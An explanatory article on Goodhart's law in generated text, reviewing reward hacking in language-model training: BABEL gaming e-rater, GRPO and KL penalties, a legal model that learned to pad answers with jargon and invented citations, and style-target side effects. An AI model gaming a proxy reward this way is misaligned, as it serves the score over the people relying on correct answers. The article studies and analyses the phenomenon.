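# Goodhart's law in generated text and images

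## What it means to optimise an output for a measurable feature

A text or image generator is a program that produces new prose or pictures on request. People want its outputs to be correct, relevant, realistic or simply good to read, but programs measure these qualities poorly or not at all. They can measure narrower things, such as the number of words in an answer, the overlap between a machine's summary and one that a person wrote, or the rating that a second program predicts for a picture. Developers and users therefore often push a generator to score higher on one of these measures. The outputs often improve at first as the score rises, but they can also get worse while it keeps rising. This problem is usually called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart.

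Educational Testing Service, an American testing organisation, uses a program called E-rater to score essays in the Graduate Record Examination, for example. According to *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (Perelman, 2020), the program adds up measurements of each essay, weighted so that the total comes as close as possible to the marks human readers gave across large collections of student essays. It measures vocabulary by the rarity of the words and their average number of characters, and organisation and development by the number of paragraphs and their average length.

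In 2014 Perelman, a long-standing critic of machine marking, and three undergraduates built a program called BABEL that turns one to three keywords into pages of nonsense full of long and rare words. Perelman submitted 38 of the program's essays to the examination's practice website. They scored from 4 to 6 on a six-point scale. Sixteen got a 6, including one that contained the sentence "Gravity catalyzes brains to transmit pendulums to remuneration". Fourteen of those 16 had between 950 and 999 words, just under the site's limit of 1,000.

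The BABEL demonstration is extreme, since no candidate could run the program in an exam hall. But the testing organisation's own researchers, Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018), also expected such nonsense essays to earn unfairly high scores, and they built a detector for them. According to Perelman's reading of their data, e-rater itself still gave the essays middling to high marks.

E-rater's measurements had a reasonable basis, because among ordinary essays, writers who know rare words usually write better. Perelman compares the measurements to the books on a stranger's shelves, which are good evidence that the owner reads, until one learns that interior decorators buy books by the foot.

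### Goodhart's law

In the early 1970s central banks began to steer the money supply to control inflation. Each country tended to target the measure of money that had until then moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account on a central-banking blog, evidently by Goodhart, describes it as remarkable that the breakdown seemed worst for the very measures the banks had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". In an interview in Radix UK's *Big data*, Goodhart calls the remark a throwaway line in a speech.

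The version of Goodhart's law that most people quote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 paper on audit in British universities, *‘Improving ratings’*. Hood and Piotrowska note in *Goodhart’s Law and the Gaming of UK Public Spending Numbers* that Strathern was following an earlier writer, Keith Hoskin.

Strathern's wording is easier to remember, but Goodhart's is more exact about what breaks, which is a relationship between two quantities. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, similarly define a Goodhart effect as optimisation making the statistical relationship between a goal and its stand-in collapse, which they think can happen in four ways. Neither Strathern's wording nor Goodhart's implies that the goal itself must suffer, since a measure can stop being informative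 without anything else changing. It is a stronger claim that people end up with less of what they wanted, and it needs a separate argument. Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, in *On the strength of goodhart's law*, discuss formal attempts to separate cases where optimising a stand-in still serves the goal from cases where it does harm.

In economics and government, the relationship breaks down because people respond to being measured. Hood and Piotrowska attribute this at least partly to incentives, since officials report a number more creatively once it carries rewards. *Goodhart's law and machine learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) extends the idea to people who alter their own data, at a known cost, because a formula will use those data to make predictions about them. A text generator can produce the long words and the padding without any such motive, because training or selection favours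 whatever scores high, regardless of why.

### Features, proxies and unmeasured qualities

A *feature* is a property of an output that a program or model can score, such as word count or predicted aesthetic appeal. A *proxy* is the feature, or sum of features, that somebody optimises in place of the quality they want. Average word length, for example, is a feature of any essay, and it becomes part of a proxy when somebody writes to score well on it. An *unmeasured quality* is anything people value in the output that the proxy does not measure.

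Which qualities go unmeasured depends on the proxy. Word count does not measure correctness, but the proxy used in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) included it. The Chinese company DeepSeek-AI trained a language model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, on mathematics, programming and logic problems. It rewarded the model equally for right answers and for putting its reasoning and answer between the proper tags. The model's accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The reward did not measure readability, and the model's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese.

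Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write r\* for the score an output deserves, which nobody can observe, and r̃ for the score the proxy gives it. The proxy is faulty wherever it fails to rank outputs in the same order as r\*, so its absolute values can be very wrong without doing harm if the order is right. Wang and colleagues also point out that a proxy gives many different outputs the same score. A word counter gives a true 100-word summary the same score as a false one, so optimising the count does not favour the true one. If false summaries are easier to produce at the required length, the optimised generator will produce more of them.

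Some proxies are themselves models. Developers train a *reward model* on human judgements to predict how good an output is. Typically, people choose between two answers, and the model learns to give the preferred one a higher score. This score reflects far more about an answer than a word count can, but it is still a proxy because the model has learned from a limited sample of judgements. Whatever went along with approval in that sample, such as an authoritative tone or neat formatting, can raise the score by itself.

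### How an output gets pushed

*Optimisation pressure* is how far the process moves outputs from what the generator would have produced without the proxy. It matters at least as much as the choice of proxy. In the same year as the BABEL experiment, researchers at the testing organisation replaced 5% of the words in essays with longer and rarer ones, and found only a modest gain in e-rater's scores. BABEL, by contrast, filled whole essays with such words and made the essays almost as long as the word limit allowed.

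The simplest way to optimise an output for a feature is to ask for it in the prompt, for example by telling the generator to write for a ten-year-old or to stay under 200 words. This does not change the generator's internal settings, and often no program computes the feature. The optimisation is stronger if the user measures each result and keeps asking until one meets the target.

A program can also adjust the output while it is being generated. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each one it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program can change those probabilities before the model draws from them, for instance by favouring short, common words when the aim is easy reading. Many image generators start from random noise and remove it over a series of steps, predicting at each step what belongs in the picture. A program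 can shift each prediction in whatever direction raises the score.

*Best-of-n* generates n outputs and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without changing the generator. There is no optimisation pressure at n = 1, and the pressure grows with n. The method can only return an output that the generator could already produce, though with a large n that output may be very unusual. Developers can also use the selected outputs as training data. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes such a stage in the development of DeepSeek-R1. The developers generated candidates with an intermediate model, selected the best, and trained further on about 800,000 samples, which included both the selected candidates and other material.

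*Reinforcement learning fine-tuning* changes the generator itself through further training, which scores its outputs and makes high-scoring ones more likely. One widely used method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each prompt, the generator produces a group of outputs (64 in that paper). GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each output's score, then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Training then makes outputs with positive results more likely and those with negative results less likely.

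Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) compares each output only with others written for the same prompt. If every answer in the group is false and the score is length, the longest answer gets the largest boost. The score can be any number that a program returns. For example, *Group Relative Policy Optimization for Image Captioning* (2025) uses CIDEr, an automatic measure of how well a caption matches captions that people wrote. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists several later variants of GRPO, including Dr. GRPO, which drops the division by the standard deviation, and DAPO, which loosens the limit on how far one update can move the model. These variants still rely mainly on the reward for the final result, so any faults in that reward affect them too.

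This kind of training can change a generator a little or a lot. In *DeepSeekMath*, it made the model's most frequent answer over repeated attempts more accurate, but did not raise the chance that at least one attempt was right. The training seems to have changed how often the model gave answers it could already produce. A year later, DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained for 10,400 steps and its responses grew much longer, although according to *DeepSeek-R1* length was not rewarded. Training can therefore greatly change properties that are not part of the proxy. In this case, longer reasoning seems to have helped.

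Developers usually discourage the generator from changing too much during optimisation. They keep a copy from before it was optimised for the proxy, called the *reference model*, and apply a *KL penalty* when the new version drifts away from it. The penalty is named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures the difference between two probability distributions, here the distributions of outputs from the two models. The penalty is near zero if the trained generator gives its outputs about the same probabilities as the reference model would, and large if it keeps producing outputs that the reference model would almost never have produced. A weight sets how much the penalty counts against the score. DeepSeekMath used a weight of 0.04, and DeepSeek-R1 used only 0.001. DeepSeek-R1 also replaced the reference model with the latest version of the generator every 400 steps, so the penalty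 kept the generator close to its recent versions but allowed it to move far from the original.

### Hard targets and soft guidance

A *hard target* is a feature that training or selection maximises, or hits exactly, with nothing else counting. Hood and Piotrowska retell a famous and perhaps apocryphal Soviet cartoon in which a nail factory, whose annual plan is set in tons, fulfils it with one enormous nail. *Soft guidance* is a feature that influences the output while something else limits its influence. The limit can take several forms:

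- a penalty, such as the KL penalty, that grows as the output or the generator moves away from some starting point;
- a cap, either on the credit the feature can earn or on the number of training steps in which it earns any;
- a range, within which every value is equally good;
- a competing aim, which the feature has to share the total score with;
- worded advice, where the prompt describes the feature and leaves the generator to weigh it against the rest of the request.

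Real systems combine competing aims with limits on optimisation. To stop the mixing of languages, *DeepSeek-R1* rewarded the model for the proportion of words in its reasoning that were in the target language, as well as for correct answers. This made the reasoning more readable but slightly reduced performance. *DeepSeek-R1* also used its reward models for helpfulness and safety only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the second round of reinforcement learning, having found that longer exposure could lead to *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score without doing what the score was meant to reward.

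Optimisation can be soft for a single feature but hard for the proxy that includes it. If training maximises only the sum of five features, it can trade each feature off against the other four, but it doesn't trade the sum off against anything else. The objective therefore gives training no reason to preserve a quality that is missing from all five.

### A worked example

Suppose a writer has 12 units of effort to divide among three qualities of an answer, in amounts a, b and c, so that a + b + c = 12. The true quality of the answer is √a + √b + √c. The square roots represent diminishing returns, since the first unit put into a quality adds more than the tenth. The proxy, √a + √b, leaves out the third quality.

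| a, b, c | Proxy | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 10 | 2.00 | 5.16 |
| 2, 2, 8 | 2.83 | 5.66 |
| 4, 4, 4 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 5, 5, 2 | 4.47 | 5.89 |
| 6, 6, 0 | 4.90 | 4.90 |

At the start the writer neglects the two measured qualities, so moving effort to them raises both the proxy and true quality. The gain from a little more a is proportional to 1/√a and the loss from a little less c to 1/√c, so the exchange raises true quality as long as c is larger than a. At 4, 4, 4 the gain and loss are equal and true quality is at its peak. Past that point the loss exceeds the gain, but the proxy doesn't include c, so it keeps rising until c reaches zero. This stage, where the proxy rises while true quality falls, is called *over-optimisation*. The final answer has a true quality of 4.90, which is lower than that of the answer the writer began with.

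The fall is also very uneven. About nine-tenths of it comes between 5, 5, 2 and 6, 6, 0, because the last units of c are the most valuable. The fall can't be seen in the proxy column, where the numbers rise from top to bottom. Detecting it requires a *held-out judge*, which is a person, metric or model that evaluates the outputs but played no part in optimising them.

The example depends on a shared budget and on a proxy that leaves out one quality. Without the shared budget, a and b could grow without reducing c, and true quality would keep rising with the proxy. If the proxy included √c, its maximum would be at 4, 4, 4, which also maximises true quality. The square roots matter less, since a theorem on omitted attributes gives a similar result for a much wider class of functions. The starting point matters a good deal, because for a writer who began at 4, 4, 4, even the first step toward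 the proxy would lower true quality.

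## A legal model rewarded for citations, jargon and length

Perelman and the students built BABEL to exploit a scoring formula. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) used GRPO to train an ordinary language model to score well on a similar formula. They used Qwen3-8B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It had to answer yes-or-no questions from *LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023), a collection of 162 legal reasoning tasks.

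Sahoo and Shenk used 16 of these tasks, on topics such as hearsay, federal jurisdiction and consumer contracts. They trained the model on 476 questions and kept 320 others, 20 per task, for testing. They prompted the model to end with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No".

### The reward

The proxy consisted only of surface features:

proxy = 1.0 × citations + 0.7 × legal jargon + 0.3 × length

Each term measures how far a response lies from the untrained model's average, in standard deviations. A response of average length scores 0 for length, and one that is a standard deviation longer scores 0.3. Each term is capped at three standard deviations in either direction, so the proxy cannot go above 6. The untrained model averaged 0.25 citations, 0.29 legal terms and 108 words per response. The standard deviation of its response lengths was about 67 words, so words beyond about 308 do not raise the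 length score.

The formula does not depend on whether the response is correct or even contains an answer. The two-word response "Answer: Yes" loses about 0.48 for its length even when it is correct. A 203-word essay without an answer gains about 0.43.

GRPO compared eight responses to each question, with a KL penalty weighted at 0.02. Generation stopped at 256 tokens. Sahoo and Shenk recorded correctness throughout training but did not use it to update the model.

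### The results

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all 320 questions | 0.500 | 0.072 |
| Share of responses with a properly formatted answer | 0.900 | 0.109 |
| Accuracy where the model answered | 0.556 | 0.657 |
| Citations per response | 0.056 | 0.609 |
| Legal terms per response | 0.094 | 1.075 |
| Words per response | 107 | 193 |

A response without an answer counts as wrong, so overall accuracy is the share of questions answered multiplied by the accuracy of those answers. That gives 0.900 × 0.556 = 0.500 before training and 0.109 × 0.657 = 0.072 after. The fall in overall accuracy is therefore due entirely to missing answers.

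Sahoo and Shenk take the rise from 0.556 to 0.657 as a sign that the model kept its legal ability, though they call it only suggestive. The second figure is based on about 35 answers, 23 of them right, and their 95% interval runs from 49% to 79%. Just over half of the 35 answers come from only two of the 16 tasks, one on consumer contracts and one on whether a sentence overrules an earlier case. If the trained model had been exactly as accurate on each task as before, it would have got 20 or 21 of these questions right, so the apparent improvement amounts to two or three questions.

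### How the answers disappeared

The most likely explanation is that responses hit the 256-token limit. In English, 256 tokens hold roughly 190 to 200 words, but the reward favoured length up to about 308 words. Training therefore made longer responses more likely, and any response that needed more than 256 tokens was cut off mid-essay. Because the prompt asked for the answer at the very end, the cutoff removed it. Losing the answer didn't lower the score, so training continued to favour long responses.

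The trained model's responses average 193 words, about what the limit allows. The spread of lengths also suggests that nearly every response reached the limit. Sahoo and Shenk report an effect size of 1.84 for length, which is the increase of 86 words divided by the pooled standard deviation, so the pooled standard deviation must be about 47 words. If the standard deviation was about 67 words before training, it must have been close to zero afterwards.

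One of their examples is a question about a contract's severability clause, which keeps the rest of the contract in force if a court strikes down one part. The untrained model correctly replied "Answer: Yes". The trained model explained the clause for 203 words without answering the question. Its explanation contained no citations and none of the legal terms that the reward counted.

Accuracy also fell faster as training went on, from 0.500 after 15 steps to 0.440 after 30, 0.333 after 45 and 0.072 at the end, after about 60. This would fit responses growing steadily longer, with few answers lost until typical responses came close to the length limit.

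Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025) saw a similar collapse in mathematics in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*. They tested a reward for correct answers plus a bonus equal to the response's length as a fraction of the length limit. By step 54, 52.9% of responses reached the limit, and accuracy suffered badly even though correct answers still earned reward. They avoided this with a length reward that peaked at half the limit and then fell.

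Sahoo and Shenk describe the collapse in their own experiment as "strategic abstention", meaning that the model learned not to commit to an answer. Their data cannot distinguish this from truncation, where the length limit cuts off the essay before the answer. Running the trained model again with a higher limit would test this. If the essays then end with an answer, the limit was removing it, but if they finish naturally without one, the model has learned to leave it out. Both explanations could be partly true, since training on responses that stop mid-essay does not teach the model to finish with an answer.

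*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports a test of this kind in mathematics, where accuracy dropped when outputs became very long. Doubling the token limit from 32,000 to 64,000 did not remove the drop, and most responses that exceeded the old limit also exceeded the new one. Sahoo and Shenk do not report such a test.

### The proof that not answering is optimal

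Sahoo and Shenk also offer a proof that never answering is the best strategy under this reward. They assume that the model can write equally long text, with as many citations and as much jargon, whether or not it adds an answer line. Leaving out that line then doesn't change the score. They add that a model that does answer will sometimes do so tersely, and that terse answers score badly. They conclude that a model that never answers does strictly better.

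The assumption that length has nothing to do with answering implies only the tie. In fact, an essay that ends with "Answer: Yes" scores about 0.01 more than the same essay without it, because it is two words longer. The strict advantage comes from comparing long essays with short answers, which violates the assumption. A long essay that ended with an answer would beat the short answer just as easily.

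The assumption also fails in the experiment, because an essay that fills all 256 tokens has no room for an answer line. The argument does establish that the reward doesn't depend on whether the model answers. This explains why the reward did nothing to preserve the answer when longer essays left less room for it, but it doesn't show that the model had any incentive to withhold one.

### Why the cap and the KL penalty did not help

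This reward already included two of the usual forms of soft guidance. The 308-word cap on length had no effect because reaching it takes about 400 tokens, and generation stopped at 256. Longer responses therefore earned more reward right up to the 256-token limit.

Length also had the smallest of the three weights, 0.3, but GRPO can cancel a weight because it divides the differences between the eight responses' rewards by the rewards' standard deviation. If none of the eight responses contains citations or jargon, as must often have happened early in training, their rewards differ only because of length. The 0.3 then multiplies both the differences and the standard deviation, so it cancels out, and a weight of 3 or 0.003 would have led to practically the same update.

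*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) illustrates the effect with two groups of scores, (0, 0.5, 1) and (0.45, 0.5, 0.55), which look alike after the division. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that removing the division improved both the quality and variety of outputs when the reward was noisy.

Other features rose along with length. By the end of training the proxy had reached about 1.7, and length accounts for only about 0.38 of that in a 193-word response. Citations and jargon must have supplied most of the rest.

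The KL penalty was far too weak to matter. Sahoo and Shenk estimate the divergence from the reference model at 0.00725 after 45 steps. Multiplied by 0.02, this gives a penalty of about 0.00015, while the proxy reward had risen by 0.26 since step 15. Even if the estimate is an average per token, the penalty for a full response is less than 0.04. GRPO's division weakened the penalty further relative to the proxy reward, because it scales small differences in score up to around 1 but leaves the penalty unchanged.

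Accuracy had already fallen to 0.333 by then. A model can write longer essays with only small changes to its word probabilities, so the divergence stayed low while the answers disappeared.

### The citation audit and the diagnostic scores

The model produced about ten times as many citations as it had before training. Sahoo and Shenk checked the citations' form automatically and found that 89.3% were implausible. They looked up the most frequent ones by hand, and some were garbled versions of famous cases, such as "Bowers v. Hardy" for *Bowers v. Hardwick* and "Shoe v. Washington" for *International Shoe v. Washington*.

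The 89.3% is a poor estimate of how many citations the model invented. The check accepts any bare case name if both parties' names have at least three characters, so it accepts "Bowers v. Hardy". For full citations, it recognises only federal publications and volumes up to 600. It would reject a genuine citation to a state court's reports, or to a volume above 600 in the Federal Reporter's second series, which runs to 999.

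Sahoo and Shenk had also designed a "Confidence Theater Score" to detect responses that merely look expert. It combines the same three features as the reward, with slightly different weights, into a number between 0 and 1. After training, almost all responses, correct or not, scored near the top, so the score no longer helped to tell correct responses from incorrect ones. Sahoo and Shenk conclude that a diagnostic must not share its features with the proxy. The reported average after training, 0.982, is also puzzling, because the published formula cannot give more than about 0.953 when each feature is capped at three standard deviations.

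Their measure of correctness during training had a different weakness. It gave 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. The average on the test questions works out at 0.10 before training and 0.03 after, a small change for a model that had almost stopped answering. The "Regret Gap", which compares gains on the proxy with gains on this measure, therefore mostly reflects the rise of the proxy. A count of responses without an answer would have shown the problem much more clearly.

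### Proposed remedies and limits

Sahoo and Shenk propose adding correctness to the reward, penalising missing answers, or counting only citations that pass their check. They did not test any of these changes. Rewarding correctness would break the tie between answering and not answering, but Xin and colleagues' mathematics experiment shows that responses can still exceed the length limit.

A penalty of 0.5 for a missing answer would still leave the 203-word essay ahead of the two-word answer, although they suggest it would be enough. It would, however, favour long essays that reach an answer before the length limit. *DAPO* (2025) addresses the limit directly with a penalty that grows as a response nears it.

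Checking citations may do little to improve a model's answers. Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs*, trained the same base model on Chinese law. They rewarded task performance throughout, and added rewards for features such as citation format only while the model kept improving on held-out questions. One of the added rewards was for citing genuine statutes, but the score for applying the right statutes rose only from 0.667 to 0.689 in this stage of training. The average score across all tasks rose from 0.767 to 0.779.

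Sahoo and Shenk's experiment used one small model, one set of weights, one training run and a deliberately bad reward. The model had little legal skill to lose, since guessing would have scored about as well on these questions. On a wider mix of tasks, Vals AI's *LegalBench* (2026), a public ranking, lists an older Qwen model of similar size at 69.56% and the leader, Claude Fable 5, at 88.56%.

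## Writing to numeric style targets: readability, formality and an author's voice

The legal model's reward favoured more citations, jargon and words, but people who ask for a style usually want a certain level of it, such as prose that a twelve-year-old can read or a letter that is slightly more formal. A program can score how far a text is from that level, which penalises overshooting as much as falling short. This removes the incentive to keep adding more of a feature, but the score does not measure the text's other qualities.

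### The Flesch-Kincaid grade

Kincaid and colleagues derived the best-known readability formula in 1975 for enlisted personnel in the US Navy. It estimates the American school grade that a reader needs to have reached:

grade = 0.39 × words per sentence + 11.8 × syllables per word − 15.59

A passage of two ten-word sentences, averaging 1.5 syllables per word, has a Flesch-Kincaid grade of 3.9 + 17.7 − 15.59, or about 6.0. Splitting each sentence into two five-word sentences with a full stop lowers the first term to 1.95 and the grade to about 4.1. The words are the same, and the new sentences may not even be grammatical.

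The formula is more sensitive to word length than to sentence length. One extra syllable in every ten words adds 1.18 grades, about as much as three more words per sentence. Neither count depends on what the words mean or on their order, so reversing the word order of every sentence would leave the grade unchanged. Like e-rater's measurements, the formula works on ordinary prose because long words and long sentences usually go with difficult material. A generator that targets a grade can change the counts without making the text any easier to read.

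### Numbers in the prompt

The simplest way to use such a scale is to put the desired value in the prompt. Olar, in *LLM Output Compliance with Handcrafted Linguistic Features*, tried this with five leading models of 2024, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus. Olar computed ten features, including word count, adjective variety and Flesch-Kincaid grade, on 1,000 CNN news articles. The prompt listed each feature's average, minimum and maximum, and the model had to reword an extract from Laurence Sterne's *Tristram Shandy* to match. Each model reworded the extract ten times with the numbers and ten times without.

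With numeric targets, all five models came closer to the average article in word count. The typical error (the root mean square over ten runs) shrank by about 40 words for GPT-4o and by more than 300 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and Command R+. The targets had much less effect on the Flesch-Kincaid grade. Three models came about half a grade closer to the target, but GPT-4o moved half a grade further away and Gemini more than a grade.

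Olar concludes that models follow concrete instructions better than abstract ones. Length may explain much of this. A text of about the right length will also tend to have about the right number of sentences, distinct verbs and distinct adjectives, so meeting one target can count as several successes. Three of the ten features do not grow with length: verbs per word, the Flesch-Kincaid grade, and the average age at which people learn the words used. The models' results on these three were mixed or hardly changed.

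Giving the models the numbers also helped when the text to reword was a typical CNN article, which already matched the averages. Without the numbers, the models changed the length even though nobody had asked them to, and their versions missed the average by well over 100 words, or more than 400 in Gemini's case.

Olar repeated the experiment with averages from Yelp reviews as the target and Oscar Wilde's "Sonnet to Liberty" as the text to reword. This time, giving the models the numbers mostly moved their outputs further from the target. In both experiments the prompt told the models to convey the meaning of the original, but Olar measured only the ten features, so an output could match all of them and mean something quite different.

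### Measuring side effects

In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) measured what else changes when a model follows a request about style. They scored texts on reading difficulty (the Flesch-Kincaid grade), formality, lexical diversity and length. Their formality score rises with the share of nouns, adjectives, prepositions and articles, and falls with the share of pronouns, verbs, adverbs and interjections. Lexical diversity is roughly how many words a text runs before it repeats itself too often.

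They rescaled each feature to run from 0 to 1 across the middle 95% of about 8,300 texts, which included news articles, Reddit posts and extracts from novels. One school grade is worth about 0.1 on this scale. A request then becomes a move from the original text's position to a target position, and a rewrite can miss the target in two ways:

- *Miscalibration* is moving too far or not far enough in the requested direction, as a share of the distance requested.
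- *Side effects* are movement in any other direction, as a share of the distance the text actually moved.

Suppose a text scores 0.5 for both difficulty and formality, and a user wants its difficulty raised to 0.9 and its formality unchanged. The rewrite scores 0.8 on both. Its difficulty rose by 0.3 instead of the requested 0.4, so its miscalibration is the 0.1 shortfall divided by 0.4, or 0.25. Its formality also rose by 0.3, and the total change was 0.42 (the diagonal of a square with sides of 0.3), so its side effects are 0.3 divided by 0.42, or 0.71.

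In the main test, Chang and colleagues took 64 texts and set 32 targets for each. Each request was for changes to three of the four features, described in phrases such as "slightly longer" or "much more formal" rather than numbers. Llama 3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, had median side effects of 0.718, almost the same as in the example above, so it moved texts about as far in other directions as in the requested one. Larger models came closer to the requested size of change, with miscalibration falling from 0.667 to 0.455 between the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, but their side effects barely improved. None of the models in the study is newer than spring 2025.

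The 0.718 figure somewhat overstates the problem. A request for three changes defines one exact direction, so a rewrite that makes all three in the wrong proportions also counts as having side effects. The results for difficulty and formality are easier to interpret. When a prompt asked Llama 3.3-70B only for a harder text, the rewrite usually became more formal as well. Requests that went against this association, such as those for a harder but less formal text, had a median error of 0.535, compared with 0.404 for requests to move both features the same way. Error here is the straight-line distance between the rewrite and the target, which combines miscalibration and side effects.

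Chang and colleagues tried forbidding the model to change anything except the target attribute, suggesting specific edits, asking it to plan its edits first, and giving levels on a scale from 1 to 10. Some of these prompts reduced miscalibration, but side effects stayed high under all of them.

Best-of-n worked better. It kept the rewrite with the lowest error across all four features, so it also penalized side effects. With four attempts, Llama 3.1-8B reached a median error of 0.404, lower than every other model achieved with one attempt, including GPT-4.1 at 0.429. Each doubling of the number of attempts, up to 128, lowered the error by at most 0.031. The small model could evidently produce rewrites with fewer side effects, but rarely did.

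### Training on one feature or on both

Chang and colleagues next used reinforcement learning fine-tuning to make such rewrites more common. They simplified the task to two features, difficulty and formality. Each request named one to change, and the other was supposed to stay the same. They trained Llama 3.1-8B with three different rewards and tested it on 1,024 requests about texts outside the training data. The table gives the averages.

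| Llama 3.1-8B | Error | Miscalibration | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Best of 128, no training | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Reward for the requested feature only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Reward for avoiding side effects only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |
| Reward for both | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |

Rewarding only the requested feature raised side effects from 0.147 to 0.366, while rewarding both features kept them at 0.160. When the request was about difficulty, for example, the single-feature reward was the same at every level of formality, so nothing in training kept formality from changing.

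The untrained model's side-effect score of 0.147 is misleadingly low because the model returned 13.2% of the texts word for word, and an unchanged text has no side effects. Its miscalibration of 0.986 is close to 1, the value it would have got by copying every text. Comparing the two trained models is fairer, and there scoring the second feature cut side effects from 0.366 to 0.160.

Scoring the second feature also made the model more accurate on the first, reducing miscalibration from 0.542 to 0.294. This is surprising because a model rewarded only for the first feature doesn't have to trade it off against anything else. Chang and colleagues conjecture that overfitting gets worse when the reward doesn't vary with one of the features, but an experiment with one small model can't settle that.

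The reverse experiment, which rewarded avoiding side effects, reduced them to 0.025, but miscalibration rose to 1.463, which is worse than leaving every text unchanged.

Chang and colleagues also report that training helped the model control difficulty and formality independently. They compared requests to move both features in the same direction with requests to move them in opposite directions, and found that the gap in side effects between the two groups shrank from 0.114 to 0.005. But most of this change came from the easier, same-direction requests, where side effects rose from 0.216 to 0.322. On opposite-direction requests, side effects fell only from 0.330 to 0.317.

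### Whether the rewrites kept their meaning

None of these rewards depended on the text's meaning, so a model could hit a style target by writing about something else. Chang and colleagues screened the rewrites for this. A small language model judged whether the original and the rewrite could be versions of the same text, and a person then reviewed every rejection and a sample of 16 acceptances. For every model and every prompt, at least 98.8% of the rewrites passed, and best-of-n did no worse.

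However, this test was very loose. It checked only whether the two texts "very broadly discuss the same topics and/or events", so a rewrite with wrong or missing details would pass. Chang and colleagues also don't report pass rates for the model after reinforcement learning, where a loss of meaning would matter most.

One of their own examples, chosen because side effects had improved so much, loses a detail in this way. The request was to make a Reddit post more formal and easier to read. The original mentions that "the girl i like" was also going to a friend's farewell party. The trained model wrote "The individual I have a romantic interest in will be referred to as x" and left out that she was going. The original also says she will probably stay in Toronto to work, but the rewrite presents this as a definite intention.

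By the formulas, this rewrite succeeds, because its formality score rose from 41.2 to 53.7 and its grade level fell from 6.0 to 5.8. Its words are longer, averaging 1.4 syllables instead of 1.1, which alone would raise the grade by 3.5. But its sentences are shorter, averaging 12.5 words instead of 22.5, which lowers the grade by 3.9. Many readers would probably find "shared acquaintances" harder than the original's "friends we have in common", even in a shorter sentence.

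In another example, the trained model was asked to make a news story about a television talent show much more informal. It filled the story with phrases like "totally getting roasted" and "all like super angry", and the average sentence grew from 23 words to 33. The grade rose from 9.9 to 12.6 instead of falling, so by the formula the chatty version is much harder to read than the newspaper's.

Chang and colleagues compared the readability formulas with a language model's judgments of which of two versions was harder to read. The formulas and the model agreed in 73% of cases. The model was the small Llama 3.1-8B, so some of the disagreement is probably its error, but the study has no human ratings of difficulty to confirm this.

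### Imitating an author one token at a time

There is no standard formula for an author's voice, so a program has to learn it from the author's texts. Ahmed (2026), in *Limits of n-gram Style Control for LLMs via Logit-Space Injection*, used one of the simplest methods. An n-gram is a run of n tokens, and Ahmed counted the runs of one, two and three tokens in an English translation of *Don Quixote*. These counts give the probability that a token follows the one or two before it in the book. As a language model wrote, Ahmed's program adjusted its score for each possible next token:

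new score = old score + λ × weighted sum of the logarithms of the n-gram probabilities

The strength λ ranged from 0 to 1. Ahmed measured both style and fluency by perplexity, which is low when a model gives a text high probability. Low perplexity under the n-gram tables meant a close match to the book's style, and low perplexity under the unmodified language model was a proxy for fluency.

At λ = 0.1, style perplexity fell 24.7%, from 4,751 to 3,578, and fluency perplexity fell from 43.4 to 21.1. Higher values made both worse, and at λ = 1 fluency perplexity was above 2,400. When the target style was news headlines or scientific abstracts, no value of λ improved the style match.

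The formula suggests an explanation for this other than over-optimisation setting in at very low pressure. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so the adjustment can only lower a token's score. According to Ahmed, the program adjusts only tokens that appear in the tables for the current context.

Suppose that after a certain pair of tokens, the book continues with one token 90% of the time and another 1% of the time. At λ = 1, the three-token table, which has a weight of 0.6, lowers the common token's score by 0.06 and the rare one's by 2.8. The table doesn't lower the score of a token that never follows that pair in the book, so that token becomes about 16 times more likely relative to the rare one, even though Cervantes's translator used the rare one there.

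If Ahmed's code follows this description, a larger λ pushes the model away from the book's own phrases. Consistent with this, the share of generated token pairs that also occur in *Don Quixote* dropped from 0.478 to 0.141 as λ rose. Ahmed instead blames the n-gram tables, which favour tokens that fit the previous two but not the wider context. That may contribute, but the experiment is poor evidence about how far a correctly built style score could be optimised before it failed.

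The evidence for the success at λ = 0.1 is also weak. It was the only success among 39 combinations of strength and corpus, and each average covers only 20 prompts. A few extreme outputs probably dominate those averages. The one unadjusted output that Ahmed prints has a fluency perplexity of 1.9, far below the average of 43.4.

Bad writing can also get good perplexity scores. One story at λ = 0.4 keeps returning to the rain on the narrator's skin and the salt on the narrator's lips. It scored better than the coherent unadjusted story on both style (393 against 784) and fluency (1.4 against 1.9). Repetition makes each token easy to predict, and neither measure penalises it.

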